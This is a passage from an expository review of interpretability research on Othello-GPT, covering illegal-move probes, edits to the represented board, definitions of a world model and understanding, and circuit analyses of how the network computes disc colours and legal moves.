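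A probe that only had to separate legal from illegal moves was right 89.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its AUROC was 0.942, which means a randomly chosen illegal move got a higher "illegal" score than a randomly chosen legal one 94.2% of the time. A probe that also had to identify the violation was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Surprisingly, the probe did worst on moves to occupied squares, the violation that takes the least knowledge of the board to spot. The token for such a square has usually appeared earlier in the sequence, so checking for repeats would catch nearly all of these moves. The probe did worse here possibly because it mostly detects whether the last move flipped any discs. The network needs to compute that anyway, and moves that flank nothing should stand out. A move to an occupied square can still line up with discs to trap, so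 the network may process it much like a legal move. Cao and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they give no baseline to show how much of the accuracy comes from the move list alone.

They also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves, although it does need legal games for comparison. It measures how far the activations travel between consecutive moves,

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert,$$

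where $z_t$ is the residual stream after move *t*. It then compares this distance with the average for that move number in 2,000 legal games. Steps after an illegal move tend to be shorter than usual, so the detector gives a high score when the four steps starting at a move are shorter, relative to those averages, than the four before it.

This distinguishes illegal moves from legal ones, but not well. The AUROC is about 0.68 for illegal moves in general, compared with 0.50 for chance. It is about 0.76 for moves that fail to flank and 0.60 for moves to occupied squares. Applying the same measure to the features of a sparse autoencoder raised the AUROC for illegal moves in general to about 0.75 at best. At the threshold Cao and colleagues chose for the original activations, the detector flagged 37% of the legal moves they used for comparison.

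The detector also depends on the moves that follow the one in question. Cao and colleagues changed one move and left the rest of the game as it was, so the later moves no longer matched the board. A high score may partly reflect disruption in the activations at several positions after the violation. They make no causal claim, and leave testing the effect of pushing the activations towards an illegal move to future work.

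## Changing the represented board and watching the moves change

A probe can recover a board that the network never uses. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose the activations have two parts and the later layers read only the second. The first part could hold a perfect copy of the board, which a probe would find, but erasing it would not change the network's output. A linear probe on hundreds of activations also has enough freedom to pick out some facts that play no role in the output.

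To test whether the network uses the represented board, a researcher can pause it partway through a run, change the activations so that the probe decodes a different board, and let the remaining layers finish. If those layers use the board, the predicted moves should change to ones that are legal on the altered board; otherwise, they stay the same.

### Editing one square

After the opening C5, C6, D6, White can play only C4 or E6. If the disc on D5 were white instead of black, White could also play B5, D3, D7 and F5. An edit that changes only D5 should therefore raise the probability of those four squares.

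Li and colleagues made edits of this kind with their two-layer probes. They ran Othello-GPT up to a chosen layer and took the activations *x* at the last move. They then specified a target board *B′*, identical to the original except for one disc's colour, and calculated the probe's cross-entropy loss *L* against it. To lower this loss, they kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations:

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

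where *p*(*x*) is the probe's output and α sets the size of each step. They repeated the step until the probe reported the altered board, ran the next layer, edited its output in the same way, and continued through the last layer.

Li and colleagues repeated the edit at each layer because later attention heads also read earlier positions in the sequence, where the activations still represent the original game. In one example, they flipped the represented disc on C4 after the fifth layer, and the sixth layer flipped it back. After they repeated the edit in later layers, the network eventually stopped reversing it.

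Researchers tested 1,000 edits that changed the represented board to one reachable in a legal game and 1,000 that changed it to one no legal game can reach. If the altered board had *N* legal moves, they took the network's *N* most probable moves and counted as errors each illegal move among them and each legal move missing from them. The network's predictions before editing averaged 2.68 errors against the reachable boards and 2.59 against the unreachable ones. Editing from the fourth layer onwards reduced these averages to 0.12 and 0.06.

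Each illegal move in the top *N* takes the place of a legal one, so errors on this measure come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at least 94% of edits to reachable boards produced exactly the right set of moves. For unreachable boards, the figure is at least 97%.

The measure is lenient in that the scorer is given the number of moves to accept and ignores how much probability each one gets. A newly legal move could therefore rank high enough to count while getting far less probability than the others. Li and colleagues also compared the full predictions with equal probability for every legal move, and saw a similar trend.

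An edit that produces a reachable board might make the activations resemble those from another real game, for which the network had learned a suitable reply as a whole. This can't explain the network's replies to unreachable boards, because no game in the training data leads to one. The later layers must instead combine information about individual squares. Many local rules, each concerned with a few squares along a line, would be enough to give the right answer on a board that differs from a familiar one by a single disc, so the result doesn't require a single general algorithm.

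The layer where the edits started also affected the results. Starting too early worked badly, probably because the first layers don't yet represent the board reliably. Starting very late changed the board that the probe read but left the model too few layers to work out the new legal moves. This suggests that the edits don't work mainly by raising the scores of particular moves directly, since an edit just before the output could also do that. It also shows why Balogh and Jelasity's last-layer probes couldn't settle whether their chess models used a board.

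Li and colleagues used the same edits to find out which squares a prediction depends on. For each square, they changed its represented contents and measured how far the probability of the network's top move fell. In the version trained on random games, the move almost always depended on the squares that made it legal. Take the strip M Y Y _, where I can play cell 4. Changing cell 3 to mine makes the move illegal, because no opposing disc is then next to the empty cell. Changing cell 2 to mine leaves it legal, because cell 3 is still trapped. The network's predictions followed the same pattern. When a move would flip several discs in a line, only the one nearest the empty cell mattered. If a move flips discs in two directions, breaking one line doesn't make it illegal, so edits to single squares can miss some of the squares involved.

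### Adding a direction

Linear probes make the edit much simpler. Nanda and colleagues took the direction their probe used for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on a particular square and added a multiple of it to the residual stream at each layer. If $w_c$ is the direction for content *c*, the probe's score for *c* is $w_c \cdot x$. Adding $\alpha w_c$ changes it to

$$w_c \cdot (x+\alpha w_c) = w_c\cdot x + \alpha\lVert w_c\rVert^2,$$

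which is higher whenever α is positive. No gradient descent is needed. Nanda and colleagues also tested erasing a disc that someone had already played, which can never happen in a real game.

| Test | Errors without an edit | Gradient descent | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: flip a disc, reachable board | 2.68 | 0.12 | not tested |
| Li and colleagues: flip a disc, unreachable board | 2.59 | 0.06 | not tested |
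| Nanda and colleagues: flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

For flips, adding a direction works about as well as gradient descent, so its main advantage is that it is easier to interpret. Gradient descent can change the activations in any way that satisfies a nonlinear probe, including ways that have little to do with how the network represents the board. Adding a single vector is a much more constrained change, and its success supports the view that later layers use the mine/yours coding.

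Nanda and colleagues then edited the network's record of which discs the last move had flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of these discs reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49. This suggests that the network uses the record. However, a disc that has just flipped always belongs to the player who just moved, so it is always "yours" to the next player. The "flipped" and "yours" directions may therefore overlap, in which case the edit could work partly by changing the disc's owner.

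The experiments also covered positions after move 30, where the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than a completely correct board. Editing the represented board in these positions still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may have a quicker method for some late positions, but changes to the board still affect its final answer.

### When edits spread, fade or fail

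Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that this is because later layers can still use information that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, and because the network may repair its own computations after an edit.

Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, got good results from editing a single layer. He trained a new network of the same design on 5 million random games, and its moves were legal in 99.8% of positions. In one example, he flipped two discs after the fourth layer, and the network gave the newly legal moves about as much probability as the others. He could also add a disc to an empty square, although the move list included no move there.

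Baldwin's result may be consistent with the earlier ones. He tuned the size of each edit, and a large enough change in one layer may outweigh the unedited information that later layers bring in. His single-layer successes are also individual examples, whereas the earlier error counts are averages over 1,000 cases.

Other edits changed more than Baldwin intended. Flipping A1 from white to black in one position shouldn't have affected the legal moves, but it also flipped B2 in the board that the probe read. As a result, the network gave B4 too little probability. The formula for adding a direction shows how this can happen. If *v* is the direction for A1 and *u* is a direction for B2, adding α*v* changes the score for B2 by

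$$\alpha\,u\cdot v,$$

which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. Baldwin couldn't tell whether the overlap came from the network or the probe. The network may represent the two squares in overlapping directions, or the probe may have learned to use B2 as a clue to A1 because neighbouring discs often have related colours.

To replace a whole board without accumulating such side effects, Baldwin worked backwards from the probe. If the probe computes scores *b* = *Wx*, the pseudo-inverse of *W*, written *W*⁺, gives activations that should produce a chosen set of scores *b′*:

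$$x' = W^{+}b'.$$

He took the board from one game, calculated *x′*, and used it to overwrite all 512 numbers at the last position in another game. The probe has 192 outputs, so the new vector lies entirely within the at most 192 dimensions that the probe reads. This makes the test severe, because anything else the network had computed at that position is lost, though attention can still bring back information from earlier moves.

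Baldwin tested about 28,000 of these replacements and found that they worked best after the fourth and fifth layers. The predictions weren't perfect, but in his example they still clearly separated legal moves on the new board from illegal ones. The board mostly reverted to the original if he made the replacement earlier, and if he made it later, the new activations lacked other information the network needed to find the legal moves. His probes read the board most accurately after the sixth layer, which is later than where the replacements worked best.

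Editing whose turn it is shows more clearly how the network builds its board. Baldwin found a direction for "Black to play" with a probe that was more than 99% accurate. When he reversed the turn after the first layer, the board that the probes read didn't change immediately, but the network rebuilt it for the other player over the next few layers, with some mistakes. In one example, it gave high probability to nearly all the moves that were legal for the new player, but also to two illegal ones. The network could still build a fairly coherent board when he reversed the turn after the third layer. It therefore seems to use the player's identity while it computes the colours, and to keep computing them through the middle layers.

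Another experiment shows that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee a useful edit. Baldwin trained a second network on games in which the players favoured one corner of the board, choosing the legal move closest to it 80% of the time. Probes identified the favoured corner with up to 99% accuracy. But the same kind of probe reached 93% on the network trained without this bias, presumably because discs tend to collect near the favoured corner. Adding the direction for another corner sometimes changed the most likely move but didn't fully reverse the preference. Stronger edits made the network give all moves similar probabilities, whether or not they were legal. The edits also changed the represented board straight away, so the probe had probably learned a mixture of the preference and the discs it tends to produce.

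In chess models, the success of an edit depends on the probe used to make it. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) compared linear probes trained on the residual stream with probes trained on the features of a sparse autoencoder. Judged by the probability the model gave to legal moves, edits succeeded 88% of the time with the residual-stream probes and 41% with the sparse-autoencoder probes. An edit can therefore fail because the direction was poorly chosen, even if the model does use a represented board.

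The right edit strength can also vary during a game. In *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis and Sukthankar (2025) found that edits to a chess model should get exponentially smaller as the move list gets longer, or the output may no longer make sense.

Together, these results suggest that several layers build the board representation while others are already using it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg compare the residual stream to scratch paper. An edit changes one entry, but later layers can overwrite it or use an older copy from another position.

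### A formal definition of a world model

People often use "world model" loosely, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose a definition that researchers can test. Let *W* be the world, in this case an Othello game in progress, and let α be the process that produces the network's input *X*, the move list. (This α has nothing to do with the strength of an edit.) A chosen layer splits the network into two functions. The first, $f_1$, turns the input into activations *Z*, and the second, $f_2$, turns those activations into the output *Y*. The activations contain a world model *M* if there are two simple functions, $\varphi_1$ from *W* to *M* and *g* from *Z* to *M*, such that

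$$\varphi_1 = g\circ f_1\circ\alpha.$$

For Othello-GPT, *M* is the list of squares labelled mine, yours or empty. The function $\varphi_1$ reads these labels from the real board, and *g* is a set of linear probes. The equation holds when $\varphi_1$ gives the same labels as running the network on the moves and applying the probes. Both functions must come from classes that the researcher has chosen in advance as simple. Otherwise *g* could compute the labels from the moves itself, and almost any activations that preserved the move list would count as containing a world model.

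Further conditions exclude cases that meet this definition for uninteresting reasons:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Learned | no comparably simple function can read *M* from the input |
| Emergent | no comparably simple function can read *M* from the output |
| Causal | *M* predicts some varying aspect of the output |
| Causally complete | *M* alone determines the whole output |

The disc colours in Othello-GPT meet the first condition reasonably well, since Garg's linear probes predicted them much less accurately from facts about who played where than from the network's activations. Whether a square is empty doesn't meet it, because a linear function of the move list can determine that, as Li and colleagues point out.

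The board is probably also emergent, at least late in the game, when the legal moves can't determine all the disc colours. Early in the game the legal moves reveal more of the board, so the case for emergence is weaker. The network's exact output scores might also contain more information than the set of legal moves. Training a linear probe on those 60 scores would test this.

The causal condition needs some care. Let *h* extract the predicted legal moves from the output, and let $\varphi_2$ apply the rules of Othello to the represented board. The condition is

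$$h\circ f_2=\varphi_2\circ g.$$

In ordinary games, a network could satisfy this equation without using its board. If it represented the board correctly but found the legal moves by a separate method, both sides of the equation would still give the right moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore recommend checking the equation on activations that the network wouldn't normally produce. Editing the board creates such activations, because the original move list and the represented board then imply different legal moves. The low error counts are good evidence that Othello-GPT's board approximately meets the causal condition.

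These interventions are not enough to show that the represented board fully determines the model's predictions. The tests measure which moves rank highest and leave out most of the detail in the probabilities. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg themselves take later work on Othello-GPT as evidence that the model combines a world model with unreliable heuristics.

The original experiment also does not quite match the definition. In a transformer, the activations that separate earlier from later computation include every position in the sequence at one layer. The original edits changed only the last position, but at several layers. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg treat this as a series of edits to different layers, each containing a version of the board. That is reasonable, but a cleaner test would edit the board at every position in a single layer.

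The definition doesn't require a network to simulate future moves or to compute the board in a particular way, so either hundreds of local rules or an orderly replay of the game could produce a world model. But the definition concerns internal representations, so perfect predictions alone wouldn't qualify a tic-tac-toe lookup table.

### From a used board to understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that Othello-GPT has "state-of-the-world understanding", meaning an internal model of how things stand. They start from the view, common in philosophy, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. Othello-GPT's internal model is dynamic because its representation of the board changes with the moves it receives.

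A sceptic could object that researchers can sometimes decode information that a system doesn't meaningfully represent. For instance, someone with the right background knowledge could find jet streams in the output of a climate model that has no variable for them, but few people would say that the model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that linear probes can read the Othello board, that the probe directions form a pattern like the board's grid, and that editing the represented board changes the predicted moves.

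The third reply is by far the strongest. A simple format makes the board easier for later layers to use, but it doesn't show that they do, and the computation that produced it could still be messy. The grid pattern is weaker evidence, as Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge. They didn't test whether the network relies on it, and Li and colleagues found a jumbled version of the grid even in probes trained on a random network.

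Beckmann and Queloz also argue that Othello-GPT treats the board as a connected system. Part of their evidence comes from the version trained on championship games, where editing squares far from a predicted move can change that move's probability. This fits expert play, which depends on the whole board. But that version represents the board less accurately and did badly on the compression test, so some of the distant effects may come from spillover between squares or from habits in human games. In the more accurate version, trained on random games, predictions depend mainly on the few squares that determine legality.

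They are careful about how far the result extends, since Othello is a small, closed world with perfect information. They also suggest that the network may switch to shortcuts near the end of a game. The successful edits after move 30 make a complete switch unlikely, but the network may still rely partly on shortcuts in some late positions.

Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, accepts that Othello-GPT uses its board representation, but argues that using a representation perfectly doesn't imply being able to acquire another. Wu's main example has two systems with the same correct map of six places and the same method for finding routes, so they give identical answers to every possible question about that map. Both then receive a complete list of the connections between six places in a new environment. One draws a new map, while the other keeps using the old one. No test on the original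 map could have revealed this difference.

Wu applies this to a claim by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who took the Othello work as evidence that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. On Wu's account, the edits support the claim if "understanding" means using a learned representation of the board to predict moves. They don't show that the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples, choose informative moves to try, or remember what it had learned. Training did produce the board representation, but that is evidence about the network together with its training procedure, which no longer runs when someone uses the finished model.

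One objection is that nobody has claimed that a world model guarantees these further abilities. Wu concedes that Ng's claim was qualified and doesn't accuse him of thinking that it does. Another objection is that the example proves little about real networks, since Wu stipulates that one system can't learn. This would be a good objection if Wu were claiming that Othello-GPT can't learn a new game, but Wu claims only that the evidence leaves the question open, and a single possible counterexample is enough to show that.

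Wu's conclusion is largely compatible with Beckmann and Queloz's. Othello-GPT understands many positions quite well if understanding a position means representing how its discs are arranged and using that arrangement to find the legal moves. The edits provide almost no evidence either way if understanding also requires the ability to learn how an unfamiliar game works. A researcher could test for that ability by keeping the network's parameters fixed, giving it games played under a changed flanking rule, and seeing whether its predictions improve as each game goes on.

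## How Othello-GPT computes the board and the legal moves

Othello-GPT's later layers use the represented board, so the model computes legal moves in two steps. It first computes the board from the list of moves, then computes the legal moves from that board. Probes and edits don't show how the model carries out either step, so researchers look for circuits, which are sets of neurons, attention heads and connections that together carry out an identifiable part of the computation.

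Lin and colleagues, who framed the problem this way in an interim report, found no sharp boundary between computing the board and computing the legal moves. The model mostly finishes computing the board around the sixth layer and the legal moves in the last two, but even the earliest layers favour some legal moves.

### Which squares are empty

Apart from the four centre squares, a square is empty exactly when its token hasn't appeared yet. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note linked from Lin and colleagues' post, traces how the first layer computes this.

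The latest move is the simplest case because its token vector already identifies the square. The first MLP also seems to have one "move detector" neuron for each of the 60 playable squares, which activates only when that square is the latest move. Each neuron pushes the residual stream away from "empty" for its square, over 100 times as strongly as the average neuron in the layer. The token vector could do this alone, so the neurons may be a redundant use of spare capacity.

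Information about earlier moves has to arrive through attention. If *w* is the probe direction for "B3 is empty", a head's contribution along that direction at position *t* is

$$\sum_{j\le t} a_{tj}\,(w\cdot W_{OV}\,x_j),$$

where $a_{tj}$ is the weight the head gives to position *j*, $x_j$ is the residual stream there, and $W_{OV}$ is the matrix the head applies to whatever it copies. The term in brackets is large and negative only at the position where someone played B3. One head puts most of its weight one move back and another puts it two moves back, so between them they mark the two previous squares as occupied. Three more heads spread their weight over every second earlier move and could cover the rest of the game.

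The evidence is strongest for the first two heads, whose contributions the note traces through several games. For longer distances, the evidence is mostly the shape of the attention patterns. Still, the method works the same way for every square, and it fits the probe results of Nanda and colleagues, who could identify empty squares almost perfectly right after the first attention heads.

### Carrying the colours forward

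A disc's colour is harder to compute because later moves can flip it. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own eight-layer Othello model and sorted its attention heads by which moves they attended to. Most heads attended to a single player's moves.

| Layer | Moves of the player about to move | Moves of the player who just moved | First or latest moves | Other |
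|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 25.0% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 62.3% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 49.9% | 37.5% | 0% | 12.6% |
| 7 | 10.2% | 11.5% | 28.8% | 49.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 26.5% | 49.2% | 24.2% |

Hazineh and colleagues write that the first four layers contain only player-specific heads, though their figures contradict this for the first two layers. They also found such heads in a one-layer model. In the eight-layer model, the early heads attend to moves from the whole game, while later heads attend mostly to recent moves.

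In the 2025 forum post *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar found that these attention patterns hardly change from game to game. A player-specific head therefore seems to attend to positions either an odd or an even number of moves back, whatever the moves were. This picks out one player's moves only as long as nobody passes, which may help explain why Garg found more illegal predictions after a pass.

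Distance matters because of the mine/yours coding. A disc that was "mine" one move ago, when the other player was about to move, is "yours" now if nothing has flipped it. Let $m_j(s)$ be +1 if the disc on square *s* was mine at position *j*, −1 if it was yours and 0 if the square was empty. Without passes, a head can estimate the disc's current label by taking a weighted vote over earlier positions:

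$$\hat m_t(s)=\operatorname{sign}\sum_{j<t} a_{tj}\,(-1)^{t-j}\,m_j(s).$$

Heads that attend an even number of moves back can copy the labels unchanged, while heads that attend an odd number back have to swap them. This is a simplified version of what Maar calls the "previous color circuit".

A plain vote would often give an outdated colour, but Maar found that the record of which discs had just flipped has the largest effect on the colour a head writes. As an invented example, suppose a white disc turned black at move 16, but the network's unfinished boards for moves 17 and 18 still show it as white. At move 19, the six previous positions get weights of 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, starting with the most recent. White would win a plain vote by 0.75 to 0.15. If the flip makes move 16 count six times as much, black wins by 0.90 to 0.75, and the network recovers from its earlier mistakes.

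In one of Maar's examples, the second layer's attention heads marked the disc on D3 as "mine", its colour before the latest move, apparently because of a flip three moves earlier. The MLP in the same layer then marked D3 as flipped by the latest move and changed it to "yours".

Maar tested the copying part on 64,000 games. He reduced the residual stream to its "flipped", "mine" and "yours" directions and an average component, then ran the attention layers on the result. On occupied squares, probes read the same colour from this output as from the full attention output 81.8% of the time. Agreement reached 97% for some combinations of square, layer and move number, and using only the "flipped" directions still gave 76.8%. Guessing between two colours would often be right, so the circuit captures a good part of what the heads do but also leaves out a lot, and Maar calls it a rough approximation.

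In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) found a similar division of labour in a smaller Othello model with six layers and 1.2 million parameters. They broke down the output of every attention and MLP layer into features from a learned dictionary, then calculated how much each earlier feature contributed to a later one. In the position they studied, one attention head copied a disc's label from two moves back, and another took labels from the previous move and swapped them.

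In the same position, the second MLP detected a flip by combining three features, one for each of the last three moves. White, Black and White had played on adjacent squares in a line, and the MLP acted as an AND gate that marked the middle disc as flipped. This check resembles the flanking rule, but it could fail if one of the discs had changed colour since it was played, because the features come from the first layer, which can hardly record more than who played where. He and colleagues selected clean examples and do not claim that the whole network works this way. For one of their features, the three largest contributors supplied only a small part of the activation, although most of the other contributors had similar meanings.

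### A rule that is often right

The most detailed account of a flip in Othello-GPT itself is another note linked from Lin and colleagues' post, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*. It starts from a position in which the network's label for C4 changed from undecided to "yours" in the second layer, just after a move on A4. Much of the change came from neuron 421 in that layer, which seems to follow this rule:

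> If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 both hold discs, mark B4, C4 and D4 as yours.

"Yours" means belonging to the player who has just moved on A4, since the board is described from the next player's side. The rule doesn't need to check D4, because it is a centre square and always holds a disc.

This rule is a heuristic because it does not depend on who owns the discs. A move on A4 may flip discs along the top row or a diagonal without flipping any in column 4. The note's test set of 50 games shows how often the rule is wrong.

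| When a player moves on A4 | Games | Neuron 421 |
|---|---|---|
| B4 and C4 are both yours | 37 | active, correct for both squares |
| B4 or C4 is empty | 6 | inactive |
| Both hold discs, but at least one is mine | 7 | active, wrong for at least one square |

When both squares hold discs, the rule is right about them in 37 of 44 games, or 84%. Cao and colleagues describe this as a circuit for the flanking rule, which overstates what the neuron does, because flanking depends on the discs' colours and the neuron ignores them.

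The network checks whether B4 is empty using one neuron that suppresses another. The move detector for A4 excites neuron 421, while neuron 377 in the first layer suppresses it. If B4 appeared earlier in the game, three attention heads carry a strong negative signal from that move to neuron 377. This shuts neuron 377 off, so neuron 421 can activate. If B4 hasn't appeared, neuron 377 continues to suppress neuron 421. The note doesn't trace the corresponding check for C4.

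When neuron 421 misfires, later layers correct the board. In the seven games where it misfired, the network settled on the right labels by the second layer in one game, by the fourth layer in four games, and by the fifth layer in two. The note doesn't identify what makes these corrections.

The rule also explains only part of the shift in C4's label. Neuron 421 supplied about 37% of the shift, and the move on A4 accounted for about 60% of that neuron's activation, so the move's effect through this neuron accounts for roughly 20% to 25% of the shift. Two other neurons that push discs in the same column towards "yours" supplied another 30% of the direct contribution from that MLP.

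Maar tried to test flip rules in general instead of tracing a single rule. Each rule specified a direction, the number of discs to flip and a disc at the far end that already belonged to the player who had just moved. He assigned a neuron to a rule if the neuron's average activation was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied than when it didn't. One neuron in the second layer, for example, seemed to detect moves at the end of a long diagonal that flip every disc up to a particular one.

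To test whether such neurons were enough to flip the right discs, Maar kept the neurons assigned to the rules that applied in each position, replaced all the others with their average activations, and compared the resulting flips with those of the intact network. The flips matched no better than when every neuron was replaced with its average, except in later layers, where most neurons stayed intact because so many had a rule.

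Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. The evidence does seem mild, because he tested only one family of rules, checked the code thoroughly on only one example and says that a bug is possible. The experiment also removed any neurons that correct misfires or check only part of a line. Its failure makes it less likely that a few dedicated neurons handle each flip, but it could also have failed if the model used many overlapping heuristics.

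### From the board to the legal moves

The second step is easier to study because its target is exact. Lin and colleagues define a board pattern as an arrangement of discs along a line that makes a move legal. They count 1,036 of these patterns, with 15 to 18 for each square.

The total seems slightly too high. Counting every combination of square, direction and number of discs gives exactly 1,036 patterns, but 76 of them are for moves on the four centre squares, which are never empty. That leaves 960 patterns for the playable squares.

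Lin and colleagues treated each MLP neuron as a yes/no detector that says "yes" when its activation exceeds a threshold. They compared the neurons with patterns on 60,000 boards, using the F1 score, as Nanda and colleagues had done for flipped discs:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

*TP* counts the neuron's correct detections, *FP* its false alarms and *FN* its misses. An F1 score above 0.99 means at most about two false alarms and misses combined for every 100 correct detections.

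A neuron could match a union of patterns, such as "G1 is legal along its row or along its diagonal", as long as they all made the same move legal. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that matched a union with an F1 score above 0.99. Those in the fifth to seventh layers covered 75.2% of all patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6% when they lowered the threshold to 0.9 and dropped the restriction to single-move neurons. If these percentages include the 76 impossible patterns, the neurons cover about 81% and 98% of the patterns that can occur.

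To test whether the neurons affect the network's predictions, Lin and colleagues switched them off in games where their patterns appeared. In the fourth to seventh layers, this lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and barely affected the other squares. Because the drop is small, the network must have other ways to find the same move.

In the last layer, however, switching off pattern neurons raised the move's probability by 15% on average, so these neurons suppress legal moves. Under the training target, every legal move should get the same probability, regardless of how many lines make it legal. Suppose earlier neurons add 2 to a move's score for each line. A move with three lines would score 6 and a move with one would score 2, so the first would be $e^{4}$, or about 55, times as probable as the second. Neurons that lower the highest scores could even out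 the probabilities.

Lin and colleagues likewise suspect that the uniform target explains the suppression, but they didn't test this. One test would be to look for the same neurons in the championship version, which wasn't trained to give all legal moves equal probability.

Some of the network's other shortcuts are much cruder. Lin and colleagues used a method called the logit lens, which applies the final output matrix to the residual stream after earlier layers, to see which moves the network would have predicted at each stage. Legal moves gained probability gradually through the layers. Among the illegal moves, empty squares next to a disc scored higher than the rest, even though being next to a disc is necessary but far from enough to make a move legal. Some neurons also respond mainly to the move number, which is a useful clue on its own because corners are impossible in the first few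 moves and more often legal later.

### Fitting a decision tree to each neuron

Lin and colleagues had to specify the patterns they were looking for. Singh and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on that study, found the rules automatically by training a decision tree to predict each neuron's activation. A decision tree is a branching set of yes/no questions about the position, such as "Is this square empty?", and each sequence of answers leads to a predicted activation. The questions could be about the contents of any square, the latest move or the discs it had flipped. They trained each tree on 6,000 games and limited it to four questions in a row.

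They measured the fit with

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum(a-\hat a)^2}{\sum(a-\bar a)^2},$$

where *a* is the true activation, $\hat a$ is the tree's prediction and $\bar a$ is the neuron's average. A perfect tree scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. In the sixth layer, 913 of 2,048 neurons, or 45%, had a score above 0.7. A tree can pass this threshold and still miss up to 30% of the variation in a neuron's activation.

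Because each tree is limited to four questions, 45% is a conservative estimate of the share of rule-like neurons. A pattern that flips *n* discs involves *n* + 2 squares, so a tree can check every square only when *n* is 1 or 2. By direct count, 428 of the 960 possible patterns flip more than two discs, though these are presumably less common in play.

Singh and colleagues then replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, one group of layers at a time, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average values, performance fell sharply, especially for neurons in the sixth and seventh layers. This is good evidence that the trees capture what these neurons contribute to the output, even where the fit is imperfect.

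In a finer test of individual lines, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for each playable square, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. Each pattern makes the square legal by flipping one disc. They zeroed the neurons that their trees linked to one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern made the square legal with control positions where only the other did.

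| Effect on the legal move | Chosen pattern, all 60 squares | Control pattern, all 60 squares | Chosen pattern, 48 outer squares | Control pattern, 48 outer squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The outer squares exclude the central 4×4 block, where the neurons were less specific. Singh and colleagues summarise the effect as 5 to 10 times stronger for the chosen pattern, but that ratio applies only to large falls in probability, mainly on the outer squares. On average, the probability fell about twice as much for the chosen pattern as for the control pattern. Some effect on the control pattern is unsurprising, since many of the neurons Lin and colleagues found respond to several patterns for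 the same move.

After the damage, the network's highest-ranked moves were still all legal in 99.4% of the affected positions across all 60 squares, compared with 99.996% before. Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms help predict the same moves.

### Heuristics or an algorithm

The A4 rule is Lin and colleagues' main example from their "bag" of independent heuristics. Unlike a general procedure for flipping discs, it doesn't generalise to other positions on the board, and it makes mistakes that later layers have to fix. Lin and colleagues also found that the model's representation of a square's contents often switches back and forth in the first five layers, as would be expected if the model were combining the outputs of many unreliable rules.

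The switching is weaker evidence than the rule. An orderly method that first copied a disc's old colour and then applied the latest flip would also change the disc's label partway through, as happened to D3 in Maar's example. The probe that Lin and colleagues used also came from the seventh layer, so some of the switching in earlier layers may reflect the probe's poor fit to those layers.

Commenters on their post dispute what the local rules show. One argues that any fast parallel computation looks like a mass of small checks. A circuit that adds two long numbers in a fixed number of steps consists of simple logical operations, and no single part of it looks like addition. A program that finds legal moves with a few nested loops also becomes a long series of local checks when it runs. If a transformer performed those checks all at once, a researcher might easily miss the loops that produced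 them.

The same commenter suggests asking whether a short rule could generate all the checks. Complexity theorists ask a similar question about circuits. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so handling every length takes a family of circuits, which could in principle have nothing in common. They call the family uniform if a single program can produce every circuit in it. By analogy, a set of heuristics that a short rule can generate could count as an algorithm written out in parallel.

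This objection is strong for the second step. A one-sentence rule generates all 960 patterns by taking every playable square, every direction and every number of discs that fits. The detectors in the later layers cover most of these patterns, so they resemble a simple program run in parallel, with an extra correction at the end for moves that several lines make legal. But each detector has its own parameters, which training had to adjust separately, so the network need not contain the rule itself.

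The objection is less convincing for the first step. A short program could generate the real flipping rules, but the A4 rule isn't one of them, and there would have to be a reason for such a program to produce it for that column and not for others. Colour copying looks more systematic, since the same heads copy colours for many squares at once. The first step may therefore combine a general method for carrying colours forward with less regular rules for updating them.

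Lee and colleagues offer some indirect support for shared structure. When they used their tensor product probe to edit the model's represented board, the predicted moves had almost no errors, even after they changed several squares at once. But the model could represent the finished board in a compact format without having a compact method for computing it.

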